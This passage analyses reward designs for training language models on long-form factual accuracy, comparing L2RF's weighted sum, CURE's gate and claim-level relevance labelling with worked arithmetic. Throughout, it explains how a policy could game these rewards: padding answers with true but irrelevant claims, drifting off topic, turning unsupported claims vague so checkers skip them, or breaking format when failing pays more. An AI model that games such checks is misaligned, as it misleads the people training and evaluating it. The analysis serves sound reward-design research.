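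In CURE, Liu and Wang use the judge's verdict only to keep the policy's claims on the question. A language model first turns the list of claims into a fluent answer, with instructions to add no outside facts. The judge then compares this answer with its own. A clumsy rewrite could lose the comparison even if the policy's claims are relevant.

The relevance score in CURE is either 1 or 0. In the last stage of training, an answer needs a score above 0.7 to pass the gate, so only a 1 passes. In effect, the policy has to write a better answer than the judge's own. A relevant answer that is slightly less complete than the judge's scores 0, the same as an answer about the wrong subject.

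### Fixed roles, forced choices and a changing opponent

In L2RF's prompt, the policy's answer is always A and the judge's is always B. Researchers who compare two finished answers often run the comparison in both orders, so that a preference for one position cancels out. L2RF can't do this, because the judge must write B after reading A. If the judge chooses B too often, it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone whether it favours its own writing, the letter B or the text it saw last.

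The judge also has no way to declare a tie. If it always settles close cases in its own favour, all four rollouts in a group may lose. Subtracting the group average then removes the effect, but the judge has provided no information about which rollout was best. If it settles close cases at random, it adds noise. Suppose all four rollouts are exactly as good as the judge's answers, so each has an even chance of winning. The probability that they all get the same verdict is

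$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

In the other seven out of eight groups, the verdicts give some rollouts higher rewards than others of equal quality. These differences average out over many questions, but they slow down learning. Adding a third verdict, "tie", worth half a win, would remove this noise whenever the judge recognised a tie.

The judge also writes a new answer to compare with each rollout. These answers may differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, the answers can differ because each of the judge's four prompts contains a different rollout. The next table shows the possible effect, using invented quality scores out of ten and assuming that the judge always identifies the better answer.

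| Rollout's quality | Quality of the judge's own answer | Result | Result against one stored answer of quality 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Win | Loss |
| 6 | 7 | Loss | Loss |
| 7 | 8 | Loss | Win |
| 8 | 6 | Win | Win |

If a judge compares each rollout with a different answer, the worst rollout can win and the second best can lose, even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the same judge compares every rollout with one stored answer, any rollout that wins is better than any that loses.

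### Comparing every rollout with the same answer

A stored reference answer removes the luck of the draw, but a verdict of win or loss still treats rollouts of quality 7 and 8 alike. A judge can avoid this by returning a degree of confidence. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference in strength between two competitors into a probability that one of them wins. If the judge's confidence implies a strength of s for the rollout and s<sub>ref</sub> for the reference, the reward is

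$$P(\text{rollout wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - s_{\text{ref}})}}$$

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, so ties need no special rule. An answer that scores 0.5 above the reference gets 0.62, and one that scores 1.5 above gets 0.82. An answer that scores 0.5 below still gets 0.38, so the policy can learn from small improvements even when its answers score below the reference.

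This design also lets the programmer subtract a length penalty from the judge's score before converting the score to a probability. L2RF instead relies on the judge following an instruction to disregard length. Suppose padding increases a rollout's lead from 0.5 to 0.8. A length penalty of 0.6 lowers the lead to 0.2 and the reward to 0.55, below the 0.62 the rollout would have earned without padding. But the penalty applies to useful detail as well as padding, so it partly offsets a reward for detail. The programmer can also set the reward to zero for particular faults, such as a fabricated citation.

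Comparing a rollout with a fixed reference answer still measures preference rather than relevance. If the stored answer about an obscure person drifts into generalities, a rollout that does the same can match it. Designers can at least inspect the stored answers before training and replace the bad ones, which isn't possible in L2RF because the judge writes its answers during training.

### Labelling relevance claim by claim

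Another approach is to judge each claim's relevance separately. SAFE does this and excludes the claims it labels irrelevant from the score.

Song and colleagues object that the relevance check removes verifiable claims. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. If the padded answer about the Harnsey Bridge had also stated, falsely, that stone arches need no foundations, the check would remove that claim, and a metric meant to find every falsehood would miss it. But a reward meant to discourage padding has to treat some verifiable claims as irrelevant. The objection applies to both uses only when the check removes verifiable claims that are also relevant.

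In 2024, Song and colleagues reported that rewriting and relevance-checking 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and that the fixed text of the two prompts alone cost about $1.70. At that price, the fixed text would cost about $6,800 for 16,000 rollouts with 25 claims each. A small open model like the one CURE uses to judge verifiability would make the check much cheaper, though perhaps less accurate.

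After the judge labels a claim irrelevant, what happens to that claim matters as much as the label. The original answer about the Harnsey Bridge made three claims, two of which were supported. The padded answer added six true statements about stone arches.

| Treatment of irrelevant claims | Precision of the original answer | Precision of the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count them like any others | 2/3 = 0.67 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
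| Remove them from the count, as SAFE does | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Keep them in the total but give no credit | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

If irrelevant claims are removed before scoring, padding doesn't change the score, so the policy has no incentive to stop. Counting them but giving them no credit makes padding lower the score. However, a relevant claim that the judge mislabels as irrelevant then lowers the score as much as a false one.

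Any such method needs a rule for deciding what is relevant. Amatya and colleagues wrote one for the two annotators in their human audit, who saw the user's request, the claim, and the sentence it came from with its neighbours:

- A claim is relevant if it gives information that the request asks for about its subject. For a biography, this covers any fact about the person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy.
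- A claim is irrelevant if it is mainly about something else, such as a related person, place, organisation or event.
- Details that the user didn't ask for are irrelevant, as are statements about the answer, the task or the model.
- Annotators assume that the claim is true.
- When unsure, they choose irrelevant.

Telling the judge to assume that the claim is true keeps relevance separate from accuracy. "The Harnsey Bridge opened in 1911" is relevant to a question about the bridge's history even though the year is wrong. This instruction is clearer than L2RF's, which allows the judge to favor an answer because it matches what the judge model learned in training.

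The rule is less clear about people and places connected with the subject. In a biography of the bridge's designer, "Ada Pell's husband was mayor of Oake" is a fact about her family, but it could also be mainly about a related person. An unsure annotator would label it irrelevant. That default makes sense in an audit, where consistency is important, but in a training reward it would discourage background information that often makes a biography easier to follow.

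Labeling claims one by one doesn't show what an answer leaves out. If a user asks who designed the Harnsey Bridge and why it closed, ten facts about the designer's work on it may all count as relevant even if the answer doesn't include the reason for the closure. Repetition causes a similar problem. In one biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers that Amatya and colleagues examined, the extractor returned "was a community leader" twice, the second time with "an" instead of "a", and both copies counted as supported. Each copy is also relevant on its own. A judge that reads the whole answer can detect both problems.

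### Scoring information density

A judge can also read the whole answer without comparing it with another. Wang and colleagues use such a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to score *information density*, meaning how much relevant information the answer gives beyond the minimum. The judge has documents about the topic and assigns one of three penalties:

| Answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Answers the question with no extra details | 1.0 |
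| Adds some relevant information | 0.5 |
| Gives a rich and comprehensive answer | 0.0 |

The reward combines this penalty with a penalty for bad formatting, such as garbled text:

$$r = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

Here f<sub>claim</sub> is 1 if the documents support every claim and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted answer with no errors therefore earns 0.8 if bare, 0.9 with some extra information and 1.0 if rich. A rich answer with a single unsupported claim earns 0. If the bare answer is certain to be correct, adding detail increases the expected reward only when the risk of introducing an error is below 20%. The penalty for bare answers is too small to offset that risk for a policy that often makes mistakes. After training, Qwen3-4B's answers on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, averaged 14.7 claims, down from 22.6.

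Wang and colleagues also tried scoring detail by dividing the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the old model's answer. This produced more claims late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. The ratio doesn't measure relevance, since an irrelevant claim counts as much as a relevant one.

All three levels of the density scale are for answers that address the question, so there is no level for an off-topic answer. The judge's prompt has a separate yes-or-no field for whether the answer fully and correctly addresses every part of the user's request, but the reward formula doesn't include it. The field's meaning is also unclear. In the prompt's worked example, a user asks about apples and bananas, and the reply claims that bananas are green. According to the documents, they are yellow, yet the example marks the request as completed. A judge that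 imitates the example would use the field to record whether the answer covers the topic.

The prompt's scale for completeness also differs from the one in the formula. An answer without explanation gets 0, an explanation that is too wordy or has too little detail gets 1, and one that is complete, clear and concise gets 2. This scale can discourage padding, which a judge that looked only for a "rich" answer might reward.

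### One drifting answer under four designs

Amatya and colleagues give an example of an answer that drifts away from its subject. The user asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model, which they had trained with L2RF's method, replied that it was unsure whether it had any information about him and offered to describe garden designers in general. It listed climate, soil and appearance as things designers consider, named three famous designers, and ended by apologising for having no information about Suarez.

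The answer scored 0.93 for factuality, which is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. It must therefore have contained at least 13 supported claims. The pairwise judge preferred the reference answer, so the relevance score was zero. This model was trained without the relevance reward, so its drift isn't evidence that the policy had learned to fool the judge.

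Labeling each claim leads to the same conclusion for a more specific reason. "Garden designers consider the soil type when designing gardens" is true, but it gives no information about Suarez's life or work. Neither do the claims about famous designers, who are at best related people. If irrelevant claims earn no credit, the answer's precision falls from above 0.93 to zero.

The designs differ more clearly if the answer stops after admitting ignorance, which would be shorter and more useful to the reader.

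| Design | The answer as written | Only the admission of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| L2RF's pairwise judge | Lost the comparison | Loses if the judge writes a convincing biography, even an invented one |
| Pairwise judge with a stored reference | Low score if the reference describes Suarez | Low score if the reference describes Suarez |
| Claim labels, no credit for irrelevant claims | Zero, because no claim is relevant | No claims to label |
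| Wang and colleagues' reward, with documents about Suarez | Zero or slightly below | Up to 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues' reward gives no credit to the drifting answer because it accepts evidence only from the documents collected for that question. Documents about Suarez are unlikely to explain how garden designers deal with soil, so the judge should label those claims unsupported. L2RF searches the web for each claim separately and can find support for any well-known truth. Restricting the evidence can therefore exclude some irrelevant claims, as a relevance judge would, provided someone has collected suitable documents for every question. The admission of ignorance scores well because it contains no claims that could be wrong.

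The pairwise judge and the claim labels can score a partly relevant answer differently. Asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described her as a New Zealand singer, said it could find little else, and then gave an account of Kiri Te Kanawa, the famous soprano. Like the answer about Suarez, this one lost the pairwise comparison and got zero. Under the audit's rule, the claim that Rangi Te Kanawa is a singer is relevant whether or not it is true, but the claims about Kiri Te Kanawa's birth and career are irrelevant. Claim labels would therefore give the answer a little credit if the evidence supported the relevant claim, and would show which sentences to remove.

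The pairwise result could have been different against another answer. If the judge had written only that it knew nothing about Rangi Te Kanawa, it might well have preferred the answer about the wrong singer. Amatya and colleagues present five drifting answers, all of which lost. But they chose them to illustrate drift with a relevance score of zero, so we can't tell from them how often the judge lets such answers win.

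## How the verdicts become a training reward

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, so someone has to decide how much a lost comparison or an uncheckable claim should lower the reward. L2RF (Chen et al.) adds the relevance verdict to the factuality score with a small weight, so an answer that loses the comparison can make up for it with accuracy. CURE (Liu and Wang) eventually uses the verdicts as a *gate*, a condition that an answer must meet before its accuracy earns any reward.

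### The sum in L2RF

A program first checks that the rollout has its reasoning and its final answer inside the required tags. If it doesn't, it is malformed and earns −1. Otherwise Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracts the claims from the final answer and compares each with Google results, while the relevance judge gives its verdict. Chen and colleagues process all the sentences and claims in parallel, which cuts the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. With F supported claims out of T, the reward is

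$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the rollout is malformed} \\[4pt] \dfrac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here w is 1 if the judge prefers the policy's answer and 0 if it prefers its own. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. Chen and colleagues' main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also favours longer answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50, ten out of ten score 0.91, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. The reward therefore favours detail even when λ is 0, as Amatya and colleagues point out. The logarithm in the detail term makes each supported claim worth less than the one before, so going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about a quarter as much as going from 0 to 10.

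The formula has no term for verifiability. VeriScore's extractor handles it by leaving unverifiable sentences out of T. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and the policy turns five of the unsupported claims into vague remarks that the extractor skips. The factuality term rises from 12/21 = 0.57 to 12/16 = 0.75, although the answer contains no new facts. That gain of 0.18 is larger than the 0.1 that depends on the relevance comparison, so the policy earns a higher total reward even if the vagueness leads the judge to prefer its own answer.

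### What a weight of 0.1 can outweigh

Suppose a user asks for a history of the Harnsey Bridge. One rollout stays on the subject, has 12 of its 20 claims supported and wins the comparison. Another drifts into an account of how stone arches work, has 28 of 29 claims supported and loses. With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, their rewards are

$$R_{\text{on-topic}} = \frac{12}{21} + 0.1 = 0.671 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{off-topic}} = \frac{28}{30} = 0.933$$

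The judge has made no mistake, and neither has the fact-checker, but the off-topic answer still earns more. To reverse the order, μ would have to satisfy

$$\frac{12}{21} + \mu > \frac{28}{30} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu > 0.362$$

A reward for detail makes the problem worse, because the off-topic answer also has more supported claims. At λ = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues also tried, μ would have to exceed 0.442.

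The policy can also drift gradually. For an answer with 20 claims, winning the comparison adds as much reward as having 2.1 more of those claims supported. If the policy adds seven true statements about arches to the on-topic answer, and the answer loses the comparison as a result, it earns 19/28 = 0.679, slightly more than the 0.671 it earned before. With six, it would earn slightly less than before.

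A high μ would let a well-written but inaccurate answer receive a higher reward than a much more accurate one, because the judge is instructed not to verify facts. At μ = 0.4, for example, an answer with 10 of 20 claims supported that wins the comparison receives 0.876, while one with 18 of 20 supported that loses receives 0.857. A high μ would also amplify the noise in close comparisons, where the verdict is little better than chance.

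However, a small weight can have more influence than the bridge example suggests. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and their precision may be similar. If two rollouts differ by 0.05 in the factuality term, a verdict worth 0.1 can determine which gets the higher reward. The verdict term can therefore discourage mild drift while the policy's answers are still alike. It can't outweigh the advantage of a fully off-topic answer that the fact-checker supports almost entirely. Chen and colleagues' ablations suggest that the term affected their training.

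In Amatya and colleagues' run, the judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, which added about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. The 0.03 average understates the term's influence on learning, because GRPO compares rewards within a group, where a win still adds 0.1 more than a loss.

Other long-form factuality rewards have a similar structure. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives general quality a weight of 0.1, alongside recall, precision and truthfulness terms whose weights add up to 1. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses L2RF's three-part reward as a baseline. Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty for low information density instead of adding a bonus.

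### CURE's first reward

CURE uses two different rewards based on judge verdicts. The earlier one teaches the policy to write claims that are worth checking, and it ignores whether they are true:

$$r_{\text{feasibility}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{rel}} + r_{\text{ver}} + r_{\text{faith}} & \text{if the output is well formed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The relevance score, r<sub>rel</sub>, is 1 or 0. The verifiability score, r<sub>ver</sub>, is the share of claims that the judge considers verifiable, and r<sub>faith</sub> is the share that faithfully restate the policy's reasoning.

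The appendix of the CURE paper reverses the two conditions, so that a malformed output would earn the sum and a well-formed one −1. This must be a misprint, since Liu and Wang describe correct formatting as a hard constraint. Training with the printed version would teach the policy to break the format.

Liu and Wang illustrate faithfulness with a question about the fastest heavy metal song. The policy's reasoning named three bands known for fast tempos and gave a confidence of 0.7 that the song came from one of them. The policy then listed the claim that a song by such a band was "likely to have the fastest tempo". The judge should reject this claim because it goes further than the reasoning. Otherwise the 0.7 confidence would be attached to a claim whose confidence the policy never estimated.

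A language model writes an answer from the policy's list of claims, leaving out any claim to which the policy gave zero confidence. The relevance judge reads this answer, so the policy can influence the verdict only through what it puts in the list.

This reward is still a sum, now of three judges' scores. An off-topic answer whose claims are all verifiable and faithful earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and a relevant answer earns more only if its other two scores add up to more than 1. But relevance accounts for a third of the maximum reward, compared with about an eleventh in L2RF. There is also less incentive to pad an answer with true statements, because supported claims earn nothing extra, although padding can still raise the share of verifiable claims.

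### CURE's gate

After another stage that trains the policy's confidence to match its accuracy, CURE returns to GRPO with a reward for factuality. Each claim has a label z, which is 1 if the search supports it and 0 if not. For a list of N claims,

$$r_{\text{fact}} = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon) & \text{if the format is correct and all three scores exceed 0.7} \\[6pt] -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

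Liu and Wang set ε to 0.6. The sum then equals F − 0.6N, so every supported claim adds 0.4 and every other claim subtracts 0.6. If a claim has a probability p of being supported, including it changes the expected sum by

$$0.4p - 0.6(1-p) = p - 0.6$$

A policy that passes the gate should therefore include any claim that is more than 60% likely to be supported. In L2RF with λ = 0, the threshold depends on the answer's current score, F/(T+1), and adding a claim raises the factuality term only if p is greater than that score. If 12 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, adding a claim that is 60% likely to be supported raises the term, but if 28 of 29 are supported, the new claim must be more than 93% likely. CURE's rule is better suited to a user who wants detail, because the policy can keep adding likely but not quite certain facts to an accurate answer.

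At ε = 0, an unsupported claim would not reduce the reward, so the policy could list every guess. At ε = 1, even a perfect list would earn 0, so adding a true claim would never increase the reward. Liu and Wang tried values from 0 to 1 and found that 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall, while 1 made the policy too cautious.

To pass on relevance, the answer written from the claims has to win its comparison. The other two scores are shares, so they allow some failures. The share of verifiable claims must be above 0.7, so an answer with 20 claims needs at least 15 verifiable ones. The uncheckable claims stay in the sum, and each lowers it by 0.6 unless the search supports it. Making an unsupported claim vague therefore doesn't remove it from the count, as it does in L2RF.

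The gate also reverses the order of the two answers about the Harnsey Bridge, assuming that both pass on verifiability and faithfulness. The on-topic answer wins its comparison and earns 12 − 0.6 × 20 = 0, and the off-topic one loses and earns −1. But if the judge wrongly prefers the off-topic answer, it earns 28 − 0.6 × 29 = 10.6. The wrong verdict changes its reward by 11.6, compared with 0.1 in L2RF. If the judge lets such an answer through with probability q, its expected reward is

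$$10.6q - (1-q) = 11.6q - 1$$

This is greater than 0 once q exceeds 0.086. So if the judge wrongly accepted 9% of answers like this one, drifting off topic would earn a higher reward on average than the on-topic answer, even if the on-topic answer always passed.

Padding also raises the reward as long as the judge still picks the answer as the winner. Each true filler claim adds 0.4, without the diminishing returns it would have in L2RF. So the gate discourages padding only as much as the judge does. If the judge preferred long answers, which the prompt forbids but may not prevent, the policy could pad almost freely.

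### When failing the gate earns more

An answer can pass all three judges and still earn less than one that fails. Liu and Wang don't discuss this weakness, and the following arithmetic is not theirs, but it follows directly from their formula. Suppose a relevant, well-formed answer has 20 claims, of which 10 are supported. Its reward is

$$10 - 0.6 \times 20 = -2$$

An answer that fails the gate earns −1. In general, if P is the factual precision, failing earns more whenever

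$$N(P - 0.6) < -1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P < 0.6 - \frac{1}{N}$$

At 20 claims the threshold is 0.55, so an answer with 11 supported claims earns the same reward as one that fails. The threshold rises from 0.40 for five claims to 0.50 for ten and 0.58 for fifty, so longer lists need a larger share of supported claims to earn more than a failing answer. CURE first teaches the policy to write long lists. The prompt used to produce its supervised examples includes instructions to give 20 or more claims if possible and not to leave any out because of low confidence.

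Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, three are readable and earn −2 each, while the fourth breaks the required format and earns −1. The group's average is −1.75, so the readable answers each have an advantage of −0.25 and the broken one has +0.75. The update therefore makes the broken format more likely.

However, a relevant answer with five of six claims supported earns 1.4, more than a failing answer, so if any rollout in the group is such an answer, the update will favour it over the failing one. The weakness matters only when every rollout is long and inaccurate, which is most likely on obscure subjects. Liu and Wang report an accuracy of 64.7% on biographies just before this stage, which is above the threshold. But CURE drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 when it answers users, while the training reward counts every claim, so the lists scored in training were probably less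 accurate.

Two simple changes would remove the incentive to fail. Dividing the sum by the number of claims would keep every passing answer at −0.6 or above, but it would stop rewarding detail. Giving failed answers a much more negative score would keep the reward for detail, but for lists of up to 30 claims that score would have to be below −18, the sum for 30 unsupported claims. A single failure in a group would then lower the average so much that all the other answers, good and bad, would receive large positive advantages.

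The same problem can occur without a gate. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for transcribing document pages. It explains that a penalty for short outputs could make an empty output score higher than one containing half the page, so the reward uses only a gate for short outputs. In both cases, the worst acceptable answer should still earn more than a failed one.

### What subtracting the group average does to a verdict

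The next table shows the rewards under both methods for a group of four rollouts about the Harnsey Bridge, again assuming that all four pass CURE's other checks.

| Rollout | Supported claims | Relevance verdict | L2RF reward | L2RF advantage | CURE reward | CURE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on topic | 12 of 20 | Wins | 0.671 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.15 |
| B, on topic | 14 of 20 | Loses | 0.667 | −0.10 | −1 | −0.85 |
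| C, off topic | 28 of 29 | Loses | 0.933 | +0.16 | −1 | −0.85 |
| D, short, on topic | 5 of 6 | Wins | 0.814 | +0.04 | 1.4 | +1.55 |

L2RF's reward encourages the off-topic answer most. CURE's reward discourages that answer and rollout B equally, although B is on topic and more accurate than A. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would change the size of these advantages but not their signs.

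If the judge rejects all four rollouts, the two methods behave very differently. In L2RF, the verdict cancels out, so the policy learns from factuality alone and the off-topic answer's advantage rises to +0.21. The result is the same if the judge prefers all four. For the same reason, subtracting a penalty from the losers is equivalent to giving the winners a bonus of the same size, as long as no rollout in the group is malformed.

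In CURE, if all four rollouts fail the gate, they all earn −1 and every advantage is zero, so the fact-checker's labels have no effect on the update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives 0/0 here, which programmers avoid by adding a small constant or skipping the group. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the group. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes the same waste with right-or-wrong rewards, where a hard question can use eight rollouts without producing a correct answer.

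How often this happens depends on how often the policy passes. If each of four rollouts independently has a one-in-three chance of winning its comparison, the rate in Amatya and colleagues' run, the probability that they all lose is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.20$$

At a one-in-ten chance it would be 0.66. The true figures are probably higher, because some questions are harder than others for all four rollouts, so the verdicts aren't independent. This is a good reason for CURE to train on relevance first, so that enough answers pass when the gate comes into use. Even after this early training, a related experiment produced occasional negative rewards, which Liu and Wang attribute to outputs that broke the gate's conditions.

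If all four rollouts pass the gate, their rewards and ranking depend only on the claims. In the bridge example, rollout C would then earn 10.6 and have an advantage of +7.1, far above the others. A judge that accepts every answer therefore gives CURE no protection against irrelevant ones.

A threshold also changes the effect of uniform leniency. If a verifiability judge overstates every rollout's share of verifiable claims by 0.1, the error cancels out in a sum such as CURE's first reward, but not in a gate with a threshold of 0.7. Rollouts with true shares of 0.65 and 0.80 would both pass instead of only the second, and the policy would no longer have a reason to prefer the more checkable answer. The threshold is therefore useful only if the judge's scores are close to the true shares.

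Neither method's reward shows which claim caused a verdict. GRPO gives every part of a rollout the same advantage. CURE applies the factuality reward only to the claim text, not to the confidence estimates, but all the claims in a rollout still share one advantage. So when rollout B loses its comparison, the update makes its 14 supported claims less likely, along with the other six.

Adding the scores before subtracting the average also loses information. An answer with a factuality term of 0.6 that wins its comparison gets the same L2RF reward as one with 0.7 that loses, so GRPO treats them as equally good. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. With two rollouts and division by the standard deviation, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2, even though an answer that satisfies both goals should receive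 a stronger signal. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them.

L2RF doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it does distinguish between those two cases. But Liu and colleagues found that omitting the division can cause another problem. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model produced the correct format 76% of the time with standard GRPO, 81% with GDPO, and 0% with GRPO without the division, although its tool-calling accuracy without the division was close to that with standard GRPO. Any method that adds a small reward to a much larger one could have a similar problem. The result isn't direct evidence against L2RF, which trains a different model on a different task, and L2RF's ablations suggest that its model does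 learn from the relevance term.

### Averages, sums and gates

The table compares three ways to combine a factuality score with a relevance verdict. All three use L2RF's F/(T+1) as the factuality score so that they can be compared. This score is 0.571 for the on-topic answer and 0.933 for the off-topic one. The gate gives −1 to any answer that loses its comparison.

| Rule | On-topic answer wins | On-topic answer loses | Off-topic answer loses | Off-topic answer wins |
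|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of score and verdict | 0.786 | 0.286 | 0.467 | 0.967 |
| Sum with μ = 0.1 | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.933 | 1.033 |
| Gate | 0.571 | −1 | −1 | 0.933 |

When the judge is right about both answers, the average and the gate rank them correctly and the sum doesn't. The average succeeds because it is equivalent to a sum with μ = 1, but at that weight an answer with no supported claims that wins its comparison gets a higher reward than one that loses with 20 out of 20 claims supported. Under the gate, an answer with no supported claims gets no reward even if it wins, but the gate doesn't distinguish a relevant answer that narrowly loses from an irrelevant one. If the judge wrongly prefers the off-topic answer, that answer ranks first under all three rules.

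Experiments outside factuality training give some support to gates. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and reducing its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the model's behaviour. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. With GRPO, it rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy on the four other test sets stayed level or fell by about a point. A gate may therefore work less well with GRPO, which both L2RF and CURE use.

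A reward can also multiply the factuality score by a judge's rating, so that the reward falls gradually instead of dropping to −1. *You Only Look Multiple Times* (2026) does this with a judge's rating of fluency and repetition when training a model to caption live video. In an earlier run without the rating, the model learned to write incoherent captions packed with facts. Because the model could also learn to exploit the judge, the developers added a small bonus based on a separate language model's score for how natural the caption is. A relevance rating could scale a factuality score in the same way, so that an answer that narrowly lost its comparison would keep most of its reward.

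*When the Judge Should Not Decide* provides evidence against gates. In this 2026 paper, each step of a model's reasoning normally received a weighted average of seven scores. If its logic or factuality score fell below 0.5, it received the lower of those two scores instead. This rule had no measurable effect on the results. The paper's explanation is that the gate still reduces all the scores to one number before they reach the training algorithm. CURE's gate does the same, but it controls the whole reward. In the reasoning experiment, the gated average had a weight of 1 and the outcome reward had a weight of 3, so even a step that failed the gate could change the total only slightly.

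## What training with these rewards achieved

Chen and colleagues report large gains in accuracy from L2RF, and Liu and Wang report even higher accuracy from CURE, although neither L2RF's sum nor CURE's gate rules out irrelevant or uncheckable claims. Amatya and colleagues retrained L2RF with far less computation and found almost no improvement.

### L2RF's published results

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7,000 questions that Llama 4 had written to resemble real users' requests for facts. The base model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, reasoning before each answer, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each question with the highest factual precision. They used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO. For comparison, they trained a version with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.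 They chose the pairs by factual precision, kept the two answers in each pair similar in length, and used no relevance judge.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks whose questions need long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
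| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with L2RF's reward | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

L2RF raised precision by 23.1 points and the detail level by 23%. Unsupported claims per answer fell by half, from 22.1 to 10.8. But almost half of the precision gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use the reward. DPO reached nearly the same precision as GRPO, so L2RF's advantage over DPO is in detail and win rate. The relevance term may explain the higher win rate, but GRPO also differs from DPO by training on the model's current answers rather than a fixed set.

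The average hides large differences between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Precision, untrained → L2RF | Supported claims, untrained → L2RF | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
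| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

The average win rate is above 50% largely because of LongFact and Biography. The other four benchmarks average 50.4%, and the result on FAVA's 141 questions could easily shift by four points by chance. These figures support Chen and colleagues' claim that L2RF did not make the answers less helpful, but they are weaker evidence that it made them more helpful.

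Factory-Hard had both the largest gain in precision and the lowest win rate. The untrained model produced only 7.8 supported claims per answer there, so it probably knew little about these subjects. Training on 7,000 other questions can't have taught it many new facts about them, although reasoning first may have helped it recall some. The trained model may have added general background statements, which would explain why the number of supported claims more than doubled while GPT-4o preferred its answers slightly less than half the time. The DPO version, which had no relevance judge, shows the same pattern more strongly, with 16.4 supported claims and a win rate of 30.1%. Chen and colleagues don't measure the relevance of individual claims, so this explanation is a guess.

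Chen and colleagues used different judges for the final evaluation, in case the model had learned to score well only with the ones used in training. They used VeriScore's original extractor and verifier, which are fine-tuned models smaller than the one that checked claims during training, and replaced the small relevance judge with GPT-4o. However, both versions of VeriScore ignore vague sentences and give credit for true but irrelevant claims, so changing the judges doesn't show whether the trained model exploited these weaknesses. No human checked the answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the cost, an estimated $4 per answer.

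One of their examples suggests why it matters that VeriScore skips vague sentences. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented many details and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The L2RF model avoided most such inventions and gave the hospital's address and its origin as an almshouse in 1736. But it also wrote that the hospital had undergone "significant transformations" and adapted to the city's needs, and it stressed the hospital's importance several times. VeriScore's extractor would probably skip some of these sentences. A single example can't show whether training made such sentences more common, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much of each answer was uncheckable.

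### What the relevance term changed

Chen and colleagues trained models with different weights for detail (λ) and relevance (μ) to see how each part of the reward affected drift, such as the drift from Leon Wildes to immigration law. The results are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
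| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
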